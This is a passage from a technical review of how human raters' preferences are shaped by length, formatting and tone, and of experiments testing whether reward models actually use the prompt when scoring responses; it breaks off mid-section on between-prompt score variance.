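The correctness scores reflect what raters believed, which may differ from what was true. At least three people rated each response, but each of them scored all of its qualities, so a good overall impression could have raised every score a rater gave. Two raters' correctness scores agreed at 0.79, where 1 is perfect, which is lower than the 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness. Averaging over raters could explain some of the difference, but so could a shared impression. If a confident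 tone made an answer seem correct, its influence would be hidden in the correctness score.

The correlations also mix differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. A hard question can lower both scores for both responses, which strengthens the correlation without helping to explain which response won. Raters may have cared about verbosity even though its correlation was near zero, since the effects could cancel if they disliked both answers that were too short and answers that were too long.

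The dataset was also unusually clean. Wang and colleagues filtered out coding prompts because their raters lacked the expertise to judge them, and they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations. In the follow-up, raw agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair and removed pairs on which raters disagreed or had no clear favourite. Presentation may have been the deciding factor in some of the discarded choices. Even when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so their preferences sometimes depended on something other than that score.

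HelpSteer2 is therefore good evidence that trained raters with detailed guidelines can produce data in which perceived correctness dominates. It is weaker evidence about actual correctness, and little evidence about casual votes on public websites.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Public arenas rank models by people's votes, so their operators have a practical reason to estimate how much style affects those votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low on the site now called LMArena. They adapted a method that Dubois and colleagues had devised to correct for the bias toward long answers in AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an automatic judge.

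The result, style control, adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry model. For a vote between an answer from model A and an answer from model B,

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, in standard deviations, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. Including the γ terms keeps credit for style, such as heavy use of bold text, out of a model's estimated strength. The ranking then estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

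When Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, the ranking changed. A later version of the analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds. Its developers warn that better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone, so controlling for tone could remove some of the effect of quality.

### What 137,000 French votes show

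The most detailed application of style control uses Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) collected 137,293 votes in which the user picked a winner. They measured only the text visible when the user voted. Their joint model covers 127,092 votes and 116 language models, and combines formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

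Bold text and vocabulary variety (how rarely words repeat within a 50-word stretch) had the most stable associations with winning. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one equally far ahead in vocabulary variety had 16.8% higher odds. If the two answers were otherwise equal, the one ahead would win 52.6% of the time for bold text and 53.9% for vocabulary variety. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both would win about 56% of the time.

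The estimates depend heavily on which other features are in the model. Bold text raised the odds of an answer being chosen by 27.0% when fitted alone, by 19.0% when the model also included headers, lists, emojis and code blocks, and by 11.0% when length and language features were added. Answers with a lot of bold text also tend to be long and full of lists, so we can't determine exactly which of these features influenced raters from the votes. Vocabulary variety may not even be a matter of style, since precise technical terms also increase it.

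Length and language features added little to prediction once the regression included model identity and formatting. With those two, it classified 63.5% of the votes correctly. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%. These figures come from the votes used to fit the regression, so the gain on new votes could be smaller still. Presentation as a whole may account for more than this gain, because formatting is already part of the 63.5% and the term for each model absorbs that model's usual style. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the model terms, the effect of bold rose from 11.0% to 29.1%.

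Small effects on single votes can add up to large effects on a ranking, because a model with a consistent style gains a little in every contest. With all the controls applied, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten places or more. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Removing those gains did not bring the ranking closer to tests of ability, which it should have done if the gains had come at the expense of substance. The original ranking correlated at 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results. The correlation fell to 0.703 with formatting controlled and to 0.635 with all features controlled. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although none of the differences was conclusive. Each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models, and everyday French questions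 differ a good deal from tests of advanced maths or science. Still, the result is consistent with capable models also formatting more, in which case style control removes some of the credit they deserve.

### Topics and tasks in the French votes

The estimated effect of bold text was positive in all 14 topics, from 15.0% higher odds in education to 63.7% in politics and government, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. The results vary more by task. The figures below give the change in odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, and an asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

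| Task | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Programming | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Writing | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
| Summarisation | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2%* |

The preference for bold appears to hold across tasks, with the likely exception of translation, where emphasis has no obvious purpose. Code blocks help in programming and hurt in writing, so their effect over all tasks together was only 0.8%, indistinguishable from zero. The theory predicts this dilution for a model with one weight per feature. A reader of a pooled regression could wrongly conclude that voters do not care about code blocks.

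The task labels are rough. Zilinskas and colleagues assigned them by keyword, did not validate them on this dataset and could not classify about a third of the prompts. They also did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the table compares one style feature across tasks but not style with substance.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the joint model, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after one exchange and by 3.1% after two or more. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of each model's work. But users choose whether to continue, so the difference may instead reflect the questions or habits of those who do.

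### Why a length coefficient does not prove bias

A positive coefficient on length means that longer answers win more often when the other measured features are equal, but unmeasured features may still differ. Suppose raters care only about how many relevant points an answer covers, and each extra point adds 0.5 to the answer's Bradley–Terry score. If answers that are 100 words longer cover 0.4 more points on average, a regression that omits coverage will give length a coefficient of about 0.2 per 100 words, even though adding 100 words of padding would not make raters more likely to choose an answer.

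A pattern in the French votes fits this explanation. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. Extra words are more likely to add something useful when an answer is short. But voters who simply prefer longer answers might also stop noticing extra length beyond a certain point.

In PRISM, Chen and colleagues detected requests for more length or detail from 24% of participants and for shorter answers from 7%. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. For these raters, at least part of the length effect was a deliberate preference, though this doesn't settle whether a reward model should apply that preference to everyone.

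Adding controls to a regression can hide bias as well as remove confounding. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The raters judged well if those answers really contained more facts, but the length itself may have created that impression. In that case, controlling for perceived factuality would shrink the length coefficient and hide the bias. Because the same votes fit both explanations, telling them apart takes an experiment that changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

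## Experiments on what raters notice and reward

In an experiment, researchers decide how the answers differ and often know which one is correct, so they can test whether the labels contain much task-specific signal before anyone trains a reward model on them. Two of the best-known experiments date from 2023. Their error rates do not apply to current models, but their findings about raters may.

### Answers to the wrong question

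In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

As an attention check, the researchers included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the competing response more than 97% of the time, so they clearly use the prompt, at least when the mismatch is this obvious.

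Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered them far less. Part of the reason may be that factual errors are hard to identify. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the error checkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Noisy error labels would make the effect of factual errors on scores look smaller than it is.

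The checkers also reported more factual errors in the misplaced responses, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other judgments. If so, asking raters about accuracy separately will not fully remove the influence of that impression.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of these outputs for errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves. The figures below are the percentages of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

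| Style | Crowd workers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one. They reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive answers, and a little over half as many in cautious ones. They found the most errors in cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest.

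Each of the researchers' percentages comes from only about 60 outputs, so the differences between styles are uncertain. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sample size to explain, but the researchers knew what they were testing for when they did their own checks. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

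### Long flawed answers against short correct ones

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) directly tested whether presentation can outweigh correctness. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions that differed in length, factual errors and language mistakes, then edited the answers by hand. They paired each answer with every other answer to the same question, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering. Twenty people whom Wu and Aji call experts, each with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

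The study reports Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert directly to Bradley–Terry scores. The table gives the number of points that a correct answer of about 100 words lost with each change.

| Change to the answer | Loss with crowd workers | Loss with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about 50 words | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical mistakes added | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| One minor factual error added | 0.10 | 0.14 |
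| Several minor factual errors added | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Several major factual errors added | 0.38 | 1.55 |

Both groups penalised short answers by about the same amount, but the experts penalised major errors four times as heavily as the crowd workers did. The ratings imply that, given a long answer with major errors and a short correct one, crowd workers would favour the long answer 58% of the time and experts would favour the short one 69% of the time.

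The major errors were not subtle; one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy separately, the workers still rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally (963 and 955). This suggests they missed the errors, rather than noticing them but caring more about length.

These workers may have been unusually careless. Their agreement with the experts was barely above chance (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so their labels may contain little signal of any kind. The expert figures are also imprecise, because some versions had as few as 28 comparisons. The penalty for short answers is hard to interpret too, since an answer half as long usually leaves something out.

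### What expertise changes

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work of three intended quality levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", for 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience compared the outputs and chose the one with the higher intended level 66.9% of the time. But that output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

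To separate the two, the researchers kept the excellent outputs and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. The excellent outputs had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

Yang and colleagues estimate the contribution of length with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage from quality and L the advantage from being longer:

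0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The estimate of Q is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.132. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, which would justify the lawyers' preference for them. The test shows that experienced professionals respond strongly to length or to something that comes with it. It does not show that they overlook mistakes, because no one checked the outputs for legal errors as part of the test.

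Expertise made a clearer difference in emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The friend version more often endorsed the user's interpretation of events, while the therapist version more often suggested another way to see them. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and lay raters found the versions about equally helpful. An overall preference vote would therefore give a reward model almost no information about this difference.

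### Quick judgments and checked ones

Taking longer does not reliably make raters more accurate. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (r = 0.099) between accuracy and the time people spent judging whether claims were true with various kinds of help. Harder claims probably take longer, which could hide a real benefit of spending more time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.7 minutes to score one against a detailed checklist, yet the checklist scores picked out the higher quality level 54.2% of the time, less often than the comparisons did. Outputs intended to be better also tended to be longer, so the comparisons may have done better partly because the lawyers chose the longer document.

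How raters use the time seems to matter more. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters who had just checked an output for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, compares labelling methods against a set of verified labels. People working without AI tools matched 76–81% of the labels. A process that combined human guidance, a language model and similar verified examples matched 84–93%. However, the same team had produced the verified labels, which may favour its process.

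Help can also mislead raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, across ten experiments on checking AI-written sentences, raters relied too much on an AI assistant when it gave them a verdict and a confidence score. They did not when it gave them only search results and quoted evidence.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Participants in PRISM rated the importance of "factual and informative" responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average, close behind helpfulness at 89.6. Weak labels are surprising given how much raters say they care about accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who placed more importance on a quality, relative to the others, also rewarded it more.

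The answer depended on how they measured the quality. With simple text measures, such as counting numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, stated priorities made almost no difference (0.09 rating points, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When they instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who especially valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, an effect of 0.93 points.

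So the weak first result probably reflects limits in the text measures more than a lack of honesty or self-knowledge in people. Participants' reasons for their choices also closely followed how factual, helpful or creative they thought the winning response was, and barely followed the measured features. Raters do seem to reward responses they perceive as having the qualities they say they want. But PRISM has no independent check of whether the responses were true, and the experiments on assertive answers show how far perceived and actual accuracy can diverge.

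### Unstable judgments

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a recorded choice reflects a settled preference. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. The two scores a rater gave to equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of 281 such comparisons.

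The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to an identical response. They judged that in 57% the content gave no basis for a real preference, and that in 32% the rater had formed a preference on the spot. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. PRISM participants also scored each reply beside others, so some scores may have changed because the other replies were different.

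Rater inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scores have little room to differ.

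Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Unstable judgments are most likely when two responses are equally good or when the question is about values.

### How disagreement limits a reward model

The InstructGPT contractors' 73% agreement is fairly typical. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, gives 60–75% as the usual range and reports nearly 80% among its own human raters. Agreement can be lower on less familiar criteria. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers judged how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. A typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

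How far disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy on single choices depends on how it is spread over the pairs. Suppose two raters, drawn at random, agree on a fraction A of pairs. If their choices are independent given the pair, the best possible accuracy lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit when every pair is equally difficult.

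| Agreement between two raters | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 73% | 73–84% |
| 80% | 80–89% |

Knowing who the rater is could raise the limit, but this is difficult in practice. In PRISM, the most useful personal information Chen and colleagues tried improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points.

The limit applies to individual choices. A reward model trained on many noisy choices can still learn what most raters prefer, and can reflect that preference more reliably than any one rater does. But if raters barely prefer one kind of answer to another, collecting more labels does not make that preference stronger. The ratings from *Style Over Substance* imply that crowd workers would favour a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors only 59% of the time.

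Majority voting can amplify a bias that raters share. If each rater independently has a 58% chance of choosing the long flawed answer over the short correct one, a majority of 25 raters will choose it about 79% of the time. Raters who all trust a confident tone will agree with one another, so high agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

### Help and appeal

Features that please raters can also help them. Headings make a long answer easier to search, and a confident tone can mean the writer knows the subject. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and the study describes voters as preferring complete and detailed answers. Even in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, answers in complex language contained somewhat fewer factual errors than those in simple language, so readers had some reason to trust them more.

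An overall rating cannot distinguish how much a response helps from how much it appeals to the rater. Adding known errors to answers, as Wu and Aji did, shows when raters favor presentation over correctness, but not whether the longer of two correct answers helps more. The reversed-length test with lawyers has the same limitation.

A better test measures what readers can do after reading. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of explanations accompanying answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and asked people how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), when 28 people saw GPT-4's explanations of its answers, their confidence in predicting its next answers rose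 from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and liking in the same experiment. Ninety-eight people judged 40 factual claims, could ask for advice in one of eight styles, and could then change their answer. Step-by-step explanations and direct statements of the key evidence were associated with the largest gains in accuracy. People most liked the style that offered plausible but tangential context, but its effect on accuracy did not match its popularity. The ranking of styles is tentative because there were only five claims for each style.

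Some benefits appear only later. *RLHS* (2025) compares people's immediate satisfaction with their ratings in hindsight and with how well the advice served them, which could reveal a recommendation that sounds good but turns out badly. The test needs an outcome that researchers can measure separately from the reader's opinion. They can do this for a factual question or a purchase, but it is much harder for a poem, where pleasing the reader is a large part of the task.

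## Tests that replace or remove the prompt

Researchers can test how much a reward model learns about the task from preference labels by keeping two responses fixed and changing the prompt. If the difference between their rewards hardly changes, the model may be ranking the responses without regard to what the user asked.

### Swapping in a random prompt

Mao and colleagues ran this test on QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model with eight billion parameters, using two datasets from its training. They computed the gap for each pair under the right prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts centred on the original values. If the model scored one response to a coding question much higher than the other, on average it scored that response higher by about the same amount when the prompt was about something else.

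Neglect of the prompt is only one possible explanation for this. An irrelevant prompt gives the model no reason to prefer the other response. Suppose one response is a working Python function, the other is a broken one, and the new prompt asks for a pasta recipe. Neither answers the request, but the working function is still better, and a person forced to choose would probably pick it too. The model can also infer the original task from the code.

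Reward gaps also do not show a penalty that applies equally to both responses. If two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and 1 and −1 under a random one, each has dropped four points for being off topic, but the gap is still 2.

QRM-Llama3-8B had already been trained on these pairs and may have memorised some of the winners. If so, its gaps on new pairs could depend more on the prompt.

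### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues reject measuring the prompt-free part of a gap by averaging each response's reward over many prompts and comparing the averages. Their reason is that training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, which makes scores under different prompts hard to compare. In their example, response A scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while response B scores 0 under those few prompts and 1 under the rest. A averages 1,000 and B averages 0.999, although B wins under 99.9% of prompts.

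They average the predicted choices instead. The prompt-free gap g is the number that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(gap under x − g) = 1/2

Subtracting g leaves the prompt-related gap, which on average favours neither response. Mao and colleagues justify this split with information theory. They require zero mutual information between the choices based on the prompt-related part and the response the model prefers on average across prompts, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. They prove that, among the splits that meet this condition, the equation above gives the one that makes the prompt-related choices as unpredictable as possible.

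In the vaccine example, the long response led by 1.0 when the user wanted a lesson and by 0.6 when the user wanted one sentence. If these were the only two prompts and were equally likely, g would be 0.8, because σ(0.2) and σ(−0.2) average exactly 1/2. The average always falls as g rises, so a computer can find g by binary search, halving the range of possible values at each step. Starting from a range of −4 to 4, the search goes as follows:

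| Value of g tried | Average predicted choice | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | Go higher |
| 2 | 0.23 | Go lower |
| 1 | 0.45 | Go lower |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | Go higher |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | Go higher |

The search needs no extra model, but it needs a weight for each prompt. In principle, the weight should reflect how likely the prompt was to produce these two responses. Developers can calculate this if they have the model that generated the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among the other sampled prompts.

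The choice of p can change the result greatly. For example, a reward model might have a gap of 3 under the right prompt and 0 under every other prompt, so its preference depends entirely on the prompt. With p = 0.5, the equation gives g = 1.5, so half of the gap counts as prompt-free. With p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues describe as a pessimistic estimate. The split is therefore more useful for comparing pairs or stages of training than for measuring what percentage of a reward does not depend on the prompt.

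### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training data. If the prompt-free part already strongly favours the chosen response, another update may strengthen that bias. If that part is small or favours the rejected response, an update either teaches the model something about the prompt or corrects an existing bias.

The algorithm computes the prompt-free gap for each pair it samples and updates the model only on pairs whose gap is below a threshold. To set the threshold, it divides recent gaps into a group of small gaps and a group of large ones, and keeps a running average of the boundary between them. Pairs above the threshold return to the dataset, where they can be sampled again a limited number of times.

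The researchers compared this with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompt-response pairs to the training data. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench. RLHFlow is a large public preference collection, and SHP consists of Reddit replies.

| Base model and data | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, RLHFlow | 72% | 77% | 82% |
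| Mistral 7B, RLHFlow | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

In the first row, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on safety and from 78% to 89% on reasoning, but only from 93% to 96% on ordinary chat. The reward models trained on SHP also selected better responses on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge. With best-of-32 sampling, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

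The gains are large and consistent, but it is unclear whether they come from the model using the prompt more. Pairs with small prompt-free gaps are often ones the model has not yet learned, so extra training on difficult pairs might itself explain the gains. A version that prioritised pairs by their total gap would have tested this, but the comparison includes only ordinary training and RRM. RewardBench also scores responses with their own prompts, so higher accuracy does not show that the model uses those prompts more.

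The experiment in which longer responses won 80% of pairs suggests a simpler mechanism. The algorithm raised average accuracy there from 50.6% to 55.8% by selecting more of the pairs in which the shorter response won. This weakens the link between length and winning in the data, which could reduce length bias even if the model learned nothing new about prompts.

### How far a wrong prompt lowers a score

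In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how each response's own score changes when its prompt is replaced, a change that score gaps can hide. They tested six released reward models with seven to eight billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 validation set. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from other conversations.

Pairing responses with the wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations across the six models, and by more than 3 for five of them. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four wrong ones, compared with 20% expected by chance. This rate fell to chance when the researchers replaced the response with a fixed, generic reply, so the original prompts were not simply raising scores regardless of the response.

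Scores also fell when the mismatch was smaller. Prompts that asked for something different on a related subject lowered scores by 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations, and prompts that asked only a sub-question of the original lowered them by 0.70 to 1.29. Rewording the original prompt without changing its meaning changed scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 on average, so scores depended mainly on what the prompt asked and much less on its exact wording.

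In a statistical model of all these scores, the match between a response and its own prompt had an effect 4 to 18 times as large as the identity of the response. This is strong evidence against the claim that reward models barely process the prompt. It does not show how they rank two relevant answers. A model could heavily penalise an answer about pasta when the user asked about Python and still choose between two Python answers by their formatting.

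Incorrectly formatted input can make a reward model appear to neglect the prompt when it would not do so in normal use. Models usually receive a special marker at the end of the text. Leaving it out reduced the penalty for a random prompt from 3.25 to 0.28 standard deviations in one model and from 3.16 to 0.51 in another. Only the model whose input format has no such marker was unaffected.

### Whether the ranking depends on the prompt

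To test whether a reward model uses the prompt when comparing two responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared its scores for responses to the same prompt with human helpfulness ratings. They measured how many standard deviations the reward rose when helpfulness rose by one standard deviation. Any penalty shared by all responses to a prompt cancels in this measure, as it does in a reward gap. A value of zero means that the rewards have no linear relation to the ratings, and a negative value means that the less helpful response tends to get the higher reward.

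| Reward model | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, random prompts | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM 8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA 7B | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

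On HelpSteer2, the six models' average agreement with raters falls from 0.39 to 0.12 without the right prompt, a drop of about 70%. On HelpSteer, it falls from 0.43 to almost zero, and three models favour the less helpful response. A specific, detailed answer may look worse than a vague one under an unrelated prompt because it is more obviously about something else.

This is the best evidence in these tests that reward models use the prompt to rank answers as well as to detect irrelevant ones. Some of the agreement that remains with a wrong prompt could also come from errors that are visible without the question.

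The results seem to conflict with the stable gaps Mao and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and data, and models appear to vary considerably. Tulu 3 kept about three-quarters of its agreement on HelpSteer2 under random prompts and had by far the smallest wrong-prompt penalty. Testing only Tulu 3 would have given a much more pessimistic picture than testing the Skywork models. Gaps on pairs from a model's own training data may also be unusually stable if the model has memorised the winners.

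### Prompts that call for a different winner

The correct gap is unclear when the prompt is irrelevant. A prompt that reverses which response is better avoids this problem, because a model that keeps its original ranking is wrong.

The reversed-instruction data from Mao and colleagues contain such prompts, some asking for the longest possible response and others for the shortest. Ordinary training on a mixture of original and reversed pairs gave the model a strong prompt-free preference for the responses that had originally lost. It had apparently learned the length rule from the new pairs and applied it too widely. Most of the drop in RewardBench accuracy was in reasoning, where the model scored 36.5%, compared with 49.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Prioritising pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised average accuracy to 51.6%, almost level with the model trained only on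 the original pairs.

The measurement is flawed in this setting because the random prompts used to estimate the prompt-free part come from the same mixture, so some also contain length instructions. If requests for short answers were more common than requests for long ones, a model that followed them correctly would appear to have a prompt-free preference for short answers. This may explain part of the result, but it would not explain the fall in accuracy on RewardBench.

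Stating a criterion can also reverse which response is preferred. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 response pairs in which the reward model receives a written criterion for judging the two responses. Three annotators wrote the criteria and, under each one, chose the better response or marked a tie. The tasks cover text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

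The training data combined 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 pairs that included a criterion. For the second group, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of two existing responses, which could be the one that had originally lost. The table compares the untrained base model, a version trained only on the ordinary pairs, and a version trained on all the pairs.

| Task being judged | Base model | Ordinary pairs only | With criteria added |
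|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 61.4% | 54.9% | 75.3% |
| Answers about images | 51.9% | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| Answers about video | 61.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |
| Answers about audio | 60.5% | 55.7% | 70.6% |
| Generated images | 47.4% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| Generated audio | 21.9% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

For text answers and for answers about images or audio, training on general preferences made the model worse at applying a stated criterion, and adding pairs with criteria raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. This fits the theory that a reward model learns to use instructions when its data contain cases where the instructions determine the winner. But for answers about video, training on general preferences alone raised accuracy, and adding pairs with criteria raised it by only about 4 more points. For generated images and audio, the criteria made almost no difference, possibly because people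 who state different criteria still tend to prefer the same picture.

The comparison with the base model is only approximate, because that model wrote out its verdicts while the trained versions gave scores. The two trained versions used the same scoring method, so the difference between them is more reliable. However, the criteria were in a system message, which the ordinary pairs did not use. The model trained only on ordinary pairs may have learned to ignore that message, and might still have followed the same request in the user's prompt. The overall accuracies also mix criteria that reverse the model's usual choice with criteria that agree with it.

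Reward models also have difficulty with exact requirements in the user's own prompt. RewardBench 2 has a category for precise instruction following, which tests whether they favour responses that meet an exact constraint. In tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, all six reward models scored lowest in this category out of the five reported, with accuracies from 30% to 49%. The same models scored 51% to 97% in the Focus category, which tests whether they favour good answers that stay on topic. The low scores don't prove that the models ignored the prompt, because they may have checked the constraint incorrectly, for example by miscounting words. But they do show that a large penalty for an unrelated prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will enforce a specific request.

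### Removing the question or part of the answer

To test reward models without the question, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with a single fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer2, the models' agreement with raters about responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.27 to 0.53 with the original prompts and from 0.07 to 0.23 with the fixed instruction. On HelpSteer, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 with the original prompts and from −0.19 to 0.21 with the fixed instruction. Both results are similar to those for random prompts, so confusion from an unrelated request does not fully explain the loss of agreement.

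Reward model scores also depend on earlier parts of a conversation. When the researchers showed reward models only the last user message from a longer exchange, the score of the final response changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model. The ranking of two responses may still stay the same if both scores move together.

Reasoning problems appear to give a different result. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu et al., 2025) found that removing the problem statement had little effect on reward scores, while changing numerical values or disrupting the flow of the reasoning had a large one. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities in the problem, so a model can often check whether each step follows from the last without seeing the question, but it can't check whether the solution starts from the right problem. Showing the model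 a problem with a flawless solution to a slightly different one would be a harder test of prompt use than deleting the question.

Researchers can also remove part of the response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) shortened the responses in preference datasets, often to half their length or less, and found that reward models trained on the openings did about as well as those trained on full responses, and sometimes better. Much of the difference between preferred and rejected responses therefore seems to appear early. This early signal could be general, such as a refusal, a friendly tone or a tidy structure, or specific to the task, such as a misunderstanding of the request, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two. It does suggest that the labels depend little on mistakes that appear only near the end, such as a wrong final answer.

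### Why scores differ between prompts

Reward models also give systematically higher scores to responses under some prompts than under others. The between-prompt variance share measures how much of the total variation in scores comes from this:

share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

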